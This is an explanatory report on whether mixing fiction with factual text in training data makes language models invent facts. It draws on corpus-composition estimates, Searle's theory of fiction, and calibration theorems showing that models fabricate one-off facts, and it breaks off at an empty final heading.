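# Does mixing fact and fiction in training data make language models invent facts?

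## What the claim says, and how much fiction the training data holds

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and they sometimes present something false as fact, such as a court case that never took place. Researchers call this hallucination. One common explanation is that models learn to make things up because their training text mixes encyclopedias and scientific papers with novels, fan fiction, satire and forum gossip, mostly without labels.

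In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, called its corpus. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text a user supplies. It produces a news story after a headline and a fairy tale after "Once upon a time". In post-training, which covers everything later, developers turn the base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example conversations and applying reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.

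Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, trace next-word prediction to Claude Shannon's 1948 paper on communication and explain it with the words "Call me Ishmael". A model of Shannon's type counts how often "me" follows "Call" in a collection of text, and how often "Ishmael" follows "me", then turns the counts into probabilities. A modern model instead uses a neural network, often with billions of adjustable numbers. At each position in the corpus, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The training procedure then calculates a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. (With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 for a p of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a p of 0.01.) It then adjusts the network's numbers so that the penalty for the same token would be slightly smaller.

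That penalty does not depend on whether the text is true. It applies in the same way to the first line of *Moby-Dick* and the first line of an encyclopedia entry on whaling. The common explanation therefore starts from a correct premise.

### What the claim runs together

Duke University Libraries published a typical version of the claim for students in January 2026, in an explainer that lists training data as one of four reasons why models still hallucinate. According to the explainer, the data mixes Reddit threads, conspiracy videos and academic research, and a model has no built-in knowledge of which are credible, so it may repeat a false claim as fact if the claim appears often enough. The explainer's example is the story that the Apollo moon landing was a hoax. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on fact-checking, similarly argues that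 training on inaccurate or misleading content leads models to generate misinformation. A broader version of the claim includes fiction, on the grounds that models absorb invented stories along with everything else and have no explicit means of telling them from the truth.

These examples involve several different problems. The Duke explainer lists sparse data and low-quality data as causes in a single sentence, but sparse data would be a problem even if the training set contained nothing false. And people present the moon-landing hoax as true, which they don't do with a novel.

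Fiction is text whose author invents people or events without asserting them as true, such as a novel that gives a detective rooms in a real London street. An error is a false statement that its writer did assert, such as a local newspaper's wrong year for the opening of a bridge. Training text can contain both. A fabrication is a specific claim that a model presents as fact but that neither the world nor its training text supports. For example, a model asked for the title of an obscure chemist's thesis may give a fluent title that no document contains. A repeated falsehood is a false claim that a model outputs because its training text contained it, such as the claim that the moon landings were faked. The term "hallucination" covers both fabrications and repeated falsehoods.

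The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Deleting documents about the moon-landing hoax could plausibly stop a model from repeating it. It is much less clear what to delete to stop a model from inventing the chemist's thesis title, since no document is its source.

A model might also present it as fact that the novel's detective lived in that London street. The sentence was in its training text, so the answer counts as a repeated falsehood. It is an odd case, though, because the sentence was fiction in the novel and became a false claim only when the model presented it as fact.

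The philosopher John Searle explained why in a 1975 essay on the logic of fictional discourse. On his account, someone who asserts a statement vouches for its truth, must give evidence if challenged, and is supposed to believe it. A newspaper reporter takes on all these commitments, but a novelist writing sentences of the same form takes on none of them for the invented parts, because writer and reader share a convention that suspends the usual rules. The novelist only pretends to assert those parts, without intending to deceive anyone, so they are not false claims.

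For a language model, the difficulty is where the convention sits. Human readers find it on the cover, or in the part of the shop where the book stands, and a corpus often contains the text without either. Searle went further and held that no feature of a text's wording or meaning marks it as fiction; only the author's intention does. Roland and So set Searle beside Ann Banfield, who located the difference in grammatical features of the prose itself, which Banfield called signposts. This is a real crux for the whole question. If fiction has reliable signposts, a next-token predictor has every reason to pick them up, since knowing the genre makes the next token easier to guess. If it has none, some passages will look the same whether or not anyone meant them as true. (A whole document usually offers more clues than a sentence, such as chapter headings or pages of dialogue, so Searle could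 be right about sentences and a model could still do well on books.)

According to Roland and So's summary, the literary scholar Catherine Gallagher argues that a character's name looks as if it refers to a particular person but does not. It evokes a type, with hints of region, class and family history, and the novel works because the character is both probable and non-existent. A fabricated citation, with its plausible author at a plausible university, fits this description well. After comparing BERT models trained with and without novels, Roland and So conclude that this capacity for plausible people who do not exist is the main thing language models gain from fiction. But a model could also learn which names sound likely from purely factual text, such as a telephone directory.

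### Three routes from fiction to false answers

"Fiction makes models hallucinate" could describe at least three different processes, and they call for different evidence.

When a user asks for the life of a little-known painter, the model has to estimate from the text so far what kind of document it is continuing. This report calls that genre inference. Biographies and biographical novels can begin in the same way. If the model treats the text as a novel, inventing a childhood for the painter is the correct continuation by the standard of next-token prediction, even though the invented details appear nowhere in the corpus. If this happens, changing only the genre cues should change how often the model invents facts, for example when the same question is placed in an encyclopedia entry and in a short story. A model pretrained without fiction should also invent less than an otherwise identical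 model given the same factual prompts, because it has not learned to continue text as a novel.

In recall of invented content, by contrast, the model correctly treats the current text as factual but reproduces something from fiction in its training data, such as a battle from a fantasy series in an answer about medieval history. To test for this, researchers could add documents about an imaginary town to the training data, ask the model a plain factual question about the town, and see whether it answers as though the town existed. The false answer should become more common as the number of added copies rises and disappear when they are removed, while answers about real towns should hardly change.

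The third possibility is that fiction takes up room the model needs for facts, without the model confusing the two. A model has only so many adjustable numbers and training steps, and those used to predict romance dialogue are not available for learning the dates of treaties. The model then stores some facts badly or not at all, and guesses. To test this, one would keep the factual text constant, add either fiction or other material, such as computer code or accurate sports reporting, and measure how many facts the model can still recall. If equal amounts of each reduce recall equally, the loss comes from limited room and not from the novels being invented. If this explanation is right, larger models should also lose fewer facts.

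Models trained only on true text still invent some facts, especially where the corpus states a fact exactly once. To find out whether fiction adds to these errors, researchers have to compare a model trained partly on fiction with one trained the same way without it, which is called an ablation. Hallucinations in the first model alone are not evidence that the fiction caused them.

The amount of fiction in a corpus matters more for some of the three routes than for others. Crowding should grow with the volume of the other text. Genre confusion only requires enough fiction for a model to learn what fiction is like, which may be a small fraction of a very large corpus. Recall depends on particular documents and how often they recur. A low share of fiction would therefore weaken the case for crowding by novels but have little effect on the case for the other two.

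### How much fiction there is

Early training data held a great deal of fiction. In 2018, OpenAI trained the first GPT on BookCorpus, a collection of about seven thousand novels, with no encyclopedia or newspaper text for the novels to contaminate. Google then used BookCorpus together with English Wikipedia to train BERT, a model that fills in hidden words from the context on both sides instead of predicting the next word. Roland and So describe BookCorpus as a reflection of the commercial fiction of the early 2010s, including bestselling authors and genres such as romance and fantasy, while *Fiction Sentence Expansion and Enhancement via Focused Objective and Novelty Curve Sampling* (2019) describes it as a dump of free, user-created fiction from a single source, most of it romance.

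Novels made up a smaller share of later corpora. The Pile, a public collection from 2020, belongs to a generation of datasets that combined separate sources. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) lists Wikipedia, Reddit and BookCorpus as typical sources. Roland and So cite Alex Reisner's count in *The Atlantic* that about one-third of the approximately 170,000 books used to train LLaMA, which Meta released in 2023, were fiction. These included more than 55,000 works, by authors such as Margaret Atwood and Stephen King.

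The count does not support Roland and So's inference that fiction makes up the great majority of such training data. Only one-third of the books were fiction, and books were one of several sources. Wettig and colleagues observe that crawled web pages typically make up most of the data even when developers add curated sources. If that was true of LLaMA, and if its novels were about as long as its other books, fiction in book form made up less than a sixth of the corpus, and probably much less.

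Wettig and colleagues give the most direct estimate of how much fiction the web contains. They took 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, after removing junk and duplicates, and sorted the pages into 24 formats. A large language model labelled a sample, and a much smaller classifier, trained to imitate those labels, labelled the rest. One format is "Creative Writing", defined as short stories, chapters from novels, poems and song lyrics. They then repeated the count on the pages that remained after each of two widely used quality filters. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that a model has rated as educational. DCLM-fasttext keeps pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. The figures are percentages of tokens for some of the formats.

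| Format | Cleaned Common Crawl | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Personal Blog | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Comment Section | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| News Article | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Nonfiction Writing | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Knowledge Article | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Academic Writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |

Creative writing is a small part of the web by this measure, smaller than product pages (11.5%) and about level with user reviews. If a model's false answers came mainly from novels, one would expect creative writing to have a larger share. Blogs and comment sections are many times larger and contain plenty of rumour and mistaken opinion, which are error in the sense above, not fiction.

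DCLM-fasttext nearly triples the share of creative writing and cuts the share of news by more than half. Developers often describe these filters as improving "quality", but this one does not select for factual accuracy. Wettig and colleagues list factual errors among the things their categories fail to capture.

This filter was also used for OLMo 2, a recent open language model whose developers disclosed its training data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether a given text was in a model's training set, reproduces their list of seven sources: filtered web pages, two collections of academic papers, mathematical web pages, mathematical proofs and code, general code, and Wikipedia with Wikibooks. None is a collection of novels, but quality filtering has probably let some of the fiction back in through the web pages. These pages are the top tenth of a larger pool, as ranked by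 the DCLM project's fastText classifier. If that selection behaves as it did for Wettig and colleagues, who kept a somewhat larger slice of a different pool, creative writing makes up around 5% of OLMo 2's web text.

Even a small percentage of these corpora is a lot of text. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 trained on 4 trillion tokens, and 1% of that is 40 billion tokens, or roughly 300,000 novels of ordinary length. That is more than a model needs to learn how novels are written, so whether fiction makes up 1% or 5% of the corpus may not matter much for genre confusion.

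It is harder to tell how much fiction other recent open corpora contain, because their published breakdowns are by source or collection. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pretraining mix of 6 trillion tokens, 13.6% of them from academic PDFs, but doesn't report how much of the rest is fiction. *Common Corpus* (2025) divides about 2 trillion tokens among six collections, the largest of which, "Open Culture", holds about 886 billion tokens, or 44% of the total. Its composition tables cover documents, words, licences and languages, but don't separate fiction from other text.

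*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) sorts English web text by register, meaning the kind of language that suits a given situation, and labels 18.1% of it "narrative". *Register Always Matters* (2025), which uses the same dataset to train models on one register at a time, explains "narrative" as news and blogs. The 18.1% is therefore not a share of fiction and can't be compared with the estimate of Wettig and colleagues, which is a tenth as large. Song lyrics and poems have their own register, "lyrical", which makes up 0.5% of the English data. Another 23.6% carries more than one label.

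Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) made the first detailed study of narrative in a web-scale training corpus, *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*. They conclude that the narrative make-up of such data remains largely unexplored. They deliberately oversampled passages that tell a story and warn that absolute figures from their dataset do not apply to the full corpus, so the dataset cannot be used to work out what percentage of the training data is fiction.

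### Texts that the labels do not settle

The 1.9% figure depends on how accurately Wettig and colleagues' classifier labels pages. The classifier matched the large model's label on 91.8% of pages overall and on 80.5% in its worst category. Those rates cover only the pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, about four-fifths of the total. Even modest error can seriously distort the estimate for a rare category. If the classifier mislabeled 1% of all other text as creative writing, the apparent share of creative writing would rise by half.

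*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a collection of 24 trillion tokens of web text, tested how reliable such labels are. A language model labelled a sample of its pages, and the developers compared those labels with the labels of two stronger models using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.85 for the type of document and 0.52 for "technical correctness". A smaller model trained on the labels later reached 0.72 on correctness, though the increase may have as much to do with the statistic as with the model. Sorting text by genre is evidently easier than sorting it by accuracy. Labelling is hard for people too. When six volunteers labelled documents by subject, type, reasoning depth and education level, their agreement with one another ranged from 0.38 to 0.54, and each of them agreed more closely with the language models than with the other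 volunteers.

Some texts mix fact and fiction, which would make them awkward to label even for a perfect annotator. A historical novel is rightly classed as creative writing, but it may correctly give the date of a battle and the name of the general who lost it. On Searle's account, a novelist can make real assertions among the pretended ones. A model that learned to treat everything in novels as unreliable would disregard some true information, and deleting historical novels from the training data would remove some facts too.

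Memoirs raise the opposite difficulty, because they are nonfiction but can look exactly like first-person novels, with scenes, remembered dialogue and private thoughts. Wettig and colleagues class them as nonfiction, which fits Searle, since the memoirist vouches for what happened. *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse* (2024) includes tests that set first-person novels against memoirs and third-person novels against biographies. Johnson and colleagues scored passages from Dolma, an open corpus of 3 trillion tokens, on features such as focalization, the degree to which a text filters events through one character's perspective. Reddit posts and Project Gutenberg books both scored high on focalization and conflict and lower on how firmly they fix events in time, while Wikipedia showed the reverse. These features separate stories from reference works, but people on Reddit are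 often telling the truth about their own lives, so a model that relied on these features alone would mistake many true stories for fiction. The creative writing category was also about as varied as the whole sample, so there is no single "fictional style" for a model to recognise.

Satire deliberately imitates the form of news, including quotes from officials. It is fiction by Searle's standard, because the writer and regular readers share the pretence, but the signal is usually the site's name. The guidelines of Wettig and colleagues define a news article by who writes and publishes it, and they include no rule for satire. Their main classifier uses each page's web address and text. A version without the address was less accurate, at 88.9%. Language models are often pretrained on the text alone, which leaves only a satirical report's absurdity to distinguish it from news, and that absurdity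 may be slight.

A growing share of stories has no human author. For *FictionalQA* (2025), researchers made documents about invented matters to study how models memorise and acquire knowledge, and mixed them into ordinary web text so that they made up 5% of what a model saw in training. These documents count as fiction here because the researchers invented the contents and never asserted them as true. However, only the research team's description of the dataset identifies them as fiction, and the model trains on the documents without that description. Labelling schemes are not well prepared for such material. *Essential-Web v1.0* has a "machine-generated" category, but its examples are garbled text and "lorem ipsum" filler, and a competent synthetic story would presumably be placed in whichever category it imitates.

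Fan wikis are probably the hardest case. An entry on a character from a fantasy series gives dates of birth and death, parentage and military career in the neutral tone of an encyclopedia. Its author has invented nothing, and the entry may be perfectly accurate about the books. Searle would count it as serious discourse about fiction, which is neither fiction nor error. Under the definitions of Wettig and colleagues it looks like a knowledge article, a label they reserve for objective, neutral writing on a moderated platform or from a reputable source. Most of the real biographies a model is trained on take the same form. Removing all creative writing from a corpus would therefore leave the entry in place, even though its sentences about a fictional general read like sentences about a real one.

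## Why a model trained only on true text can still invent facts

Even if a developer could delete every novel, fan wiki and mistaken news story from a corpus, a model pretrained on the remaining true statements would still invent some facts. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved this for facts that follow no pattern, and showed that the rate of invention depends on how many of those facts the corpus states only once.

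The proof assumes a much simpler setting than real training. Each training document contains at most one fact, and every stated fact is true. The documents are independent random draws from a source that never changes. The model generates documents without prompts, and the proof concerns how often those documents state something false. Since the training text contains no false statements for the model to repeat, every false statement it produces is a fabrication.

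The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at Salumeria. Birthdays are another example. Arithmetic is different because a model can learn the rule from examples and apply it to new numbers, so there is no statistical reason for it to get such facts wrong.

Kalai and Vempala make two more assumptions. The first is that false statements of the relevant kind greatly outnumber true ones, as they do for lunches. The second, which they call regularity, is that given the training data, all statements missing from it are equally likely to be true. Regularity fails for people who eat the same lunch every day, and a model that learned such habits might fabricate less.

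### Counting one-off facts

The theorem relies on a method for estimating how much of a source is missing from a sample. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

Suppose that in a sample of 10,000 statements about people's birthdays, 2,000 give a fact found nowhere else in the sample. The other 8,000 give facts that appear more than once, such as Einstein's birthday, which might appear dozens of times. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that it is one of the 2,000 and that its fact is therefore missing from the remaining 9,999. The removed statement came from the same source as the others, so we can treat it as a new statement. About 20% of new birthday statements will therefore give a fact that the sample lacks.

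If a fact makes up a share q of all statements, a sample of n statements misses it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the fact adds q(1 − q)ⁿ to the expected share of new statements whose facts are missing from the sample. The same fact appears exactly once with probability nq(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹, so it adds q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ to the expected number of one-off facts divided by n. The two expressions differ only by a factor of 1 − q, which is very close to 1 for a rare fact. For a common fact in a large sample, both are close to zero. The number of one-off facts divided by n therefore estimates the share of new statements whose facts are missing, without requiring knowledge of how many facts exist or how often each one comes up.

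### From unseen facts to false statements

The other ingredient is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala define a similar property for statements, counting different wordings of a statement as one. A model is calibrated if, for every probability z, the statements it generates with probability z have an average probability of z in the source of the training text. Miscalibration measures how far a model departs from this, on a scale from 0 to 1.

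About 20% of new birthday statements give facts that are missing from the sample, so at least about 20% of the birthday statements a calibrated model generates must also be missing from it. The model can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. For a person the sample never mentions, it will give the right date about once in 365 tries, so nearly all of that 20% is false.

A model could avoid this by only repeating statements from its training data. Everything it produced would be true. However, it would give those statements a total probability of 100% when they make up only 80% of new text, which is a miscalibration of 0.2. The theorem allows for exactly this exchange:

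fabrication rate ≥ one-off share − miscalibration − (3/δ) × (facts ÷ falsehoods) − √(6 ln(6/δ) ÷ n)

The one-off share is the number of one-off facts divided by n, the number of training documents. The third term allows mainly for lucky guesses and shrinks as the ratio of falsehoods to facts grows. The last term allows for error in the Good–Turing estimate and shrinks as the sample grows. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ, so a smaller δ gives more certainty but a weaker bound.

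For a perfectly calibrated base model and the 10,000 birthday statements, the first two terms give a fabrication rate of at least 20%, but the corrections are large in a sample this small. At 99% certainty, with 364 false dates for each true one, the third term alone is about 0.82, so the theorem gives no positive minimum. At 90% certainty, the minimum is about 7%. If each fact had a million false versions, as a detailed statement about someone's lunch might, the minimum at 99% certainty would be about 14%. Birthdays also fit the regularity assumption only roughly, because learning one person's birthday rules out the other 364 dates for that person.

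Kalai and Vempala also show that nobody can prove a much higher minimum in general. They describe a simple program that memorises the sample. In the birthday example, it would repeat a known fact 80% of the time and pick an unseen statement at random the other 20%. With a large sample, the program is almost perfectly calibrated, and it fabricates at most 20% of the time. It would be useless as a language model, but it satisfies the assumptions.

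### Judging whether a statement is valid

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive the same result from a broader argument, which also covers prompts and answers of "I don't know". They compare generating text with a task that looks easier, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Half the statements in this test come from the source of the training text, which is again free of errors. The other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take the test: it accepts a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

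generation error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − (valid statements ÷ falsehoods) − miscalibration

Miscalibration here means only the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text those statements make up.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing the test with what the model generates. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2E) of the test. If the model accepts a falsehood, it must also generate it with a probability above 1/E, more than twice that share. The model can also wrongly reject true statements. Suppose these make up 20% of real text, and so 10% of the test. Statements below the threshold then make up 20% of a calibrated model's output. Almost all of that output must be false, because there are few true statements and each one below the threshold has a tiny probability.

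This reproduces the birthday result. The model gives a low probability to every birthday it has not seen, so it rejects the 20% of true statements missing from its training data. Its misjudgement rate is 10%, and doubling that gives 20%. The correction for valid statements is 1/364, or about 0.3 percentage points.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why pretraining should produce calibration. Suppose the statements that a model accepts make up 80% of real text, but the model gives them 90% of its probability. Scaling those probabilities down would reduce the average penalty of −log p, so training should remove the mismatch, provided the network is flexible enough to do this. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this account, since the base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and the match became worse after reinforcement learning. But those measurements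 only test calibration over four options, and Kalai and Vempala concede that measuring their version, which covers every statement a model might make, would take too much computation for many models.

For questions with one right answer, Kalai and colleagues prove a version of the one-off bound that suits birthdays better. Its correction for sample size is (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N, where N is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and a one-off share of 20%, the correction is about 0.90, which exceeds the share, so the bound again guarantees nothing. With a billion examples and the same share, the correction falls to 0.005, and a calibrated model must fabricate at least 19% of the time. Nearly all country capitals, by contrast, appear many times in training data, so their bound is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

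Real corpora contain errors, which Kalai and colleagues discuss under the heading "garbage in, garbage out". Base models may copy these errors as well as fabricate, so they expect error rates above the minimum they derive. They consider this self-evident and do not treat it formally, so their theorem can't be used to estimate how much the copied errors add. They also note that post-training reduces some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

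Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) discuss the conjecture that removing errors from the corpus and adding examples of abstention would resolve most hallucinations in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*. They call the conjecture natural but conclude that it is wrong. The theorem supports the claim that a model trained on a clean corpus would still fabricate some facts. Whether most hallucinations would remain depends on how many real hallucinations concern one-off facts, which can't be determined from the theorem.

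The result also applies only to calibrated models. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, rejects the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". This program never hallucinates, but it predicts ordinary text very poorly. Post-training can also move a model away from calibration and towards abstaining, although scoring rules that reward guessing discourage this.

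### Testing the bound

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory by changing how often facts recur in training data. They took 20,000 facts from the film database IMDb, each consisting of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They gave some facts many more copies than others, drew 5,000 training statements, and fitted a bigram model, which chooses each item based only on the one before it. The model then generated 5,000 statements, and any not among the 20,000 facts counted as a hallucination.

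As the share of one-off facts in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem allows the hallucination rate to be lower than the share of one-off facts because the models trained on more of these facts were also less well calibrated.

In the experiment, the model invented facts more often as the share of one-off facts rose, as predicted, but the number of different facts rose too. The training set always held 5,000 statements, which contained 5,000 different facts when the one-off share was 100% and at most 2,500 when it was 0%. A higher share therefore gave the model more to learn. A bigram model can also invent facts by splicing together two films that share a director, and it has more chances to do so when the training set contains more films. Both effects may have contributed to the rise, along with the one that Kalai and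 Vempala describe.

Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned four small neural language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on synthetic biographies. Each biography gave a person's name, birth date, home town, college, degree subject, job title and employer. The one-off share ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and models trained on data with a lower share learned faster and hallucinated less. The number of training examples was again fixed, at 10,000, so these results have the same weakness. The models had already been pretrained on ordinary text, so the experiment tests fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

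Separate experiments address that weakness by keeping the facts the same and repeating some of the examples to make the model miscalibrated. In the bigram model, giving extra weight to about 6% of the training statements halved the hallucination rate in some cases. In T5-Small, with a one-off share of 27.65%, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training, and the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions about the biographies stayed about where it was before the repetition began, while it kept improving slowly in a model trained without repetition.

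Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition makes the model more confident about the repeated facts, so it generates those more often and facts it has barely learned less often. If so, repetition makes the model more likely to generate facts it has already learned, without teaching it new ones. That would be little help to a user who asks about someone those facts don't cover. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model trained this way might bring up the repeated facts too readily.

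In the GPT-2 models, however, repeating examples at the end of training increased hallucination, while repeating them at the start reduced it by 8–10%. Repeating examples at both stages made little difference in any of the four models. GPT-2 predicts the next token from the text before it, as most chatbots do, so its smaller reduction is probably the better guide to current systems. The results agree with the theory that miscalibration can reduce fabrication, but show that it doesn't always.

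### Invented citations

Some of the best-known fabrications are references to books and articles that do not exist. Kalai and Vempala say their theorem does not explain these. Authors want people to find their work, so a title usually appears on a CV, a university page, several indexes and other people's reference lists. Few references should therefore be one-off facts, and the theorem's minimum rate of invention for references should be close to zero.

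Language models still invent facts. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, completed in 2001. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama gave three different titles, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007, and all the titles and dates were wrong.

Kalai and Vempala suspect that models invent citations because of limited capacity, since a network has to store an enormous number of references along with everything else. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a poor model, one that cannot represent the facts well enough however often they appear in its training data. Their clearest example is an old type of model that chooses each word from the previous two. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence beginning with "He", it uses only the words "out of", so it cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" is correct. If both sentences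 are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. This explanation doesn't require any fiction in the training data either, but for citations it is an unproven hypothesis.

The argument that references recur is also uncertain, because it relies on how academics publicise their work rather than on a count of references in a corpus. The theorem depends on how often a fact appears in the training text, and developers remove duplicates and discard most web pages before training. An obscure thesis listed on four websites might therefore appear once or not at all. Facts that appear only once could explain some invented citations, though probably not those for widely cited papers.

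### One-off details in novels

Novels are full of details that appear only once, such as a minor character's birthday or what somebody ate on a train. If these count as one-off facts, fiction might raise the minimum rate of fabrication. Neither version of the theorem deals with novels, so this is an inference from the mathematics.

The bound requires only a fixed set of statements that count as facts, whether or not they are true of the real world. Miao and Kearns tested it on biographies of people who don't exist, so it should also apply to fictional characters. Suppose a corpus contains the 10,000 statements about real birthdays and another 10,000 about the birthdays of characters in novels, and 9,000 of the second group are one-offs. One-offs then make up 55% of the combined set, compared with 20% of the statements about real birthdays alone.

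That increase is misleading, because Kalai and Vempala prove that the bound also applies separately to each type of fact. Among statements about real people, the one-off share is still 20%. The increase comes entirely from fictional characters, and inventing a birthday for a new character in a new story is not an error. As long as the model keeps the two types of statement apart, one-off details in novels should not raise the minimum for real facts.

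A historical novel may include an invented lunch for Napoleon that is mentioned nowhere else in the training data. If the model treats the lunch as a fact about Napoleon, the share of facts of that type that appear only once goes up, which raises the minimum rate at which the model invents them. How often this happens depends on how well the model infers that a text is fiction.

Novels could also affect the bound by replacing factual text in a corpus of fixed size, as computer code or any other material could. Some facts that would have appeared twice would then appear once, and some that would have appeared once would disappear. The share of facts that appear exactly once may change little, though, since Kalai and Vempala note that in many long-tailed distributions the fraction of items that appear exactly once stays roughly the same as a dataset grows.

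A calibrated base model will invent birthdays even if every sentence in its corpus is true, so fiction is not necessary for fabrication. Fiction might still increase the rate of fabrication, because the theorem gives only a minimum. If that minimum is 20%, a model trained without novels might fabricate 20% of the birthdays it states and a model trained with them 40%, and both results would be consistent with the theorem.

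## How a model tells fact from fiction, and when it fails

Whether fiction raises the fabrication rate above that minimum depends partly on how well a model distinguishes fictional text from factual text. It has to do this mostly from clues in the text itself.

### Prediction as a weighted sum over genres

Suppose, for simplicity, that a corpus contains only fiction and non-fiction. The best possible prediction of the next token is then a weighted sum of two predictions:

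P(next token | text so far) = P(fiction | text so far) × P(next token | fiction, text so far) + P(non-fiction | text so far) × P(next token | non-fiction, text so far)

The vertical bar means "given". The weights are the probabilities that the text belongs to each genre. Each weight is the genre's share of the corpus multiplied by the probability that a document of that genre would begin this way, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. A real corpus has many more genres, which adds terms to the sum but doesn't change its form.

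For example, suppose fiction makes up 10% of the documents, and a text opens with "Dr Ellen Marsh came to the valley in the winter of 1911." Nothing else in the corpus mentions Marsh. Suppose also that 3 in every 10,000 works of fiction open with a line like this, and 1 in every 10,000 other documents. A million documents would then include 30 such openings from the 100,000 works of fiction and 90 from the other 900,000 documents, so the weight on fiction is 30 out of 120, or 25%.

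The document might instead open with an encyclopedia heading, such as "Marsh, Ellen (physician)". If 1 in 10,000 works of fiction and 50 in 10,000 other documents open this way, the million documents contain 10 fictional examples and 4,500 others, so the weight on fiction falls to about 0.2%.

After the first opening, a model that followed the formula exactly would write fiction about a quarter of the time. Each token it produced would become part of the text so far, so a sentence about the doctor's private thoughts would raise the weight on fiction, and the model would keep writing the story. If the user wanted a real person's biography, this would be a genre error, because the model would have continued the wrong kind of document.

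The encyclopedia heading almost eliminates that error, but it adds no information about Marsh. Suppose the entry continues "Marsh was born in". The next word in an encyclopedia is nearly always a place, but the corpus doesn't include Marsh's birthplace. The best prediction spreads probability over many places, according to how often encyclopedias name them for similar people. If no place gets more than 8%, the model will name the right one at most 8% of the time, even with zero weight on fiction.

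This second error is the kind of fabrication that Kalai and Vempala's theorem describes, and it happens even though the model has identified the genre correctly. The genre may even make the problem worse. An encyclopedia writer who doesn't know where somebody was born usually leaves the sentence out, so the corpus contains few examples of "was born in" followed by an admission of ignorance.

The formula describes an ideal predictor. A real network doesn't contain the formula or a list of genres, and training pushes it towards that ideal only as far as doing so lowers the penalty on its next-token predictions.

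### What a model gains by identifying the genre

We can estimate the size of that incentive by comparing a model that always gives fiction a weight of 10% with one that identifies the genre correctly. When the text is a novel and the next word occurs only in fiction, the first model gives that word a tenth of the probability that the second does, so its penalty is higher by −log 0.1, or about 2.3. When the text is non-fiction and the next word occurs only in non-fiction, its penalty is higher by −log 0.9, or about 0.1. In a corpus that is 10% fiction, identifying the genre therefore reduces the average penalty by at most 0.33 per token. The reduction is almost zero for words such as "the", which are common in both genres, but small reductions can recur throughout a document.

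Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, derive the same quantity for true and false statements. Their training examples contain two statements each, such as one about the capital of France and one about Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ, both statements are true. Otherwise, random answers replace the right ones in both. If there are very many possible answers, a model that detects whether the first statement is true can lower its average penalty on the second by

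−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

The saving peaks at about 0.69, when half the examples are true. When 99% are true it is only about 0.06, but that was enough for a very small transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, to learn the distinction. The network memorised the right answers within about 1,000 batches of training examples. Its internal state began to separate true examples from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, and the network then became less confident about the second statement whenever the first was false.

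The separation still emerged when 99.9% of the examples were true, but not when all of them were, so a model may need to see some false text to learn how it differs from true text. However, the separation did emerge from purely true examples in a simpler version, where part of the network was fixed in advance. These networks had a single layer and read only four tokens at a time, so the result is a reason to test whether heavily cleaned corpora keep language models from learning the difference, not evidence that they do.

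The incentive to identify genre is also limited, because doing so only helps where genre changes the next token. In fan wikis, which read like encyclopedias, it often changes little. Learning which castles belong to which fantasy kingdom helps a model predict the text, but learning that the kingdom doesn't exist helps less. Other documents, such as reviews that call the kingdom fictional, can supply that information.

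### Models as simulators of authors

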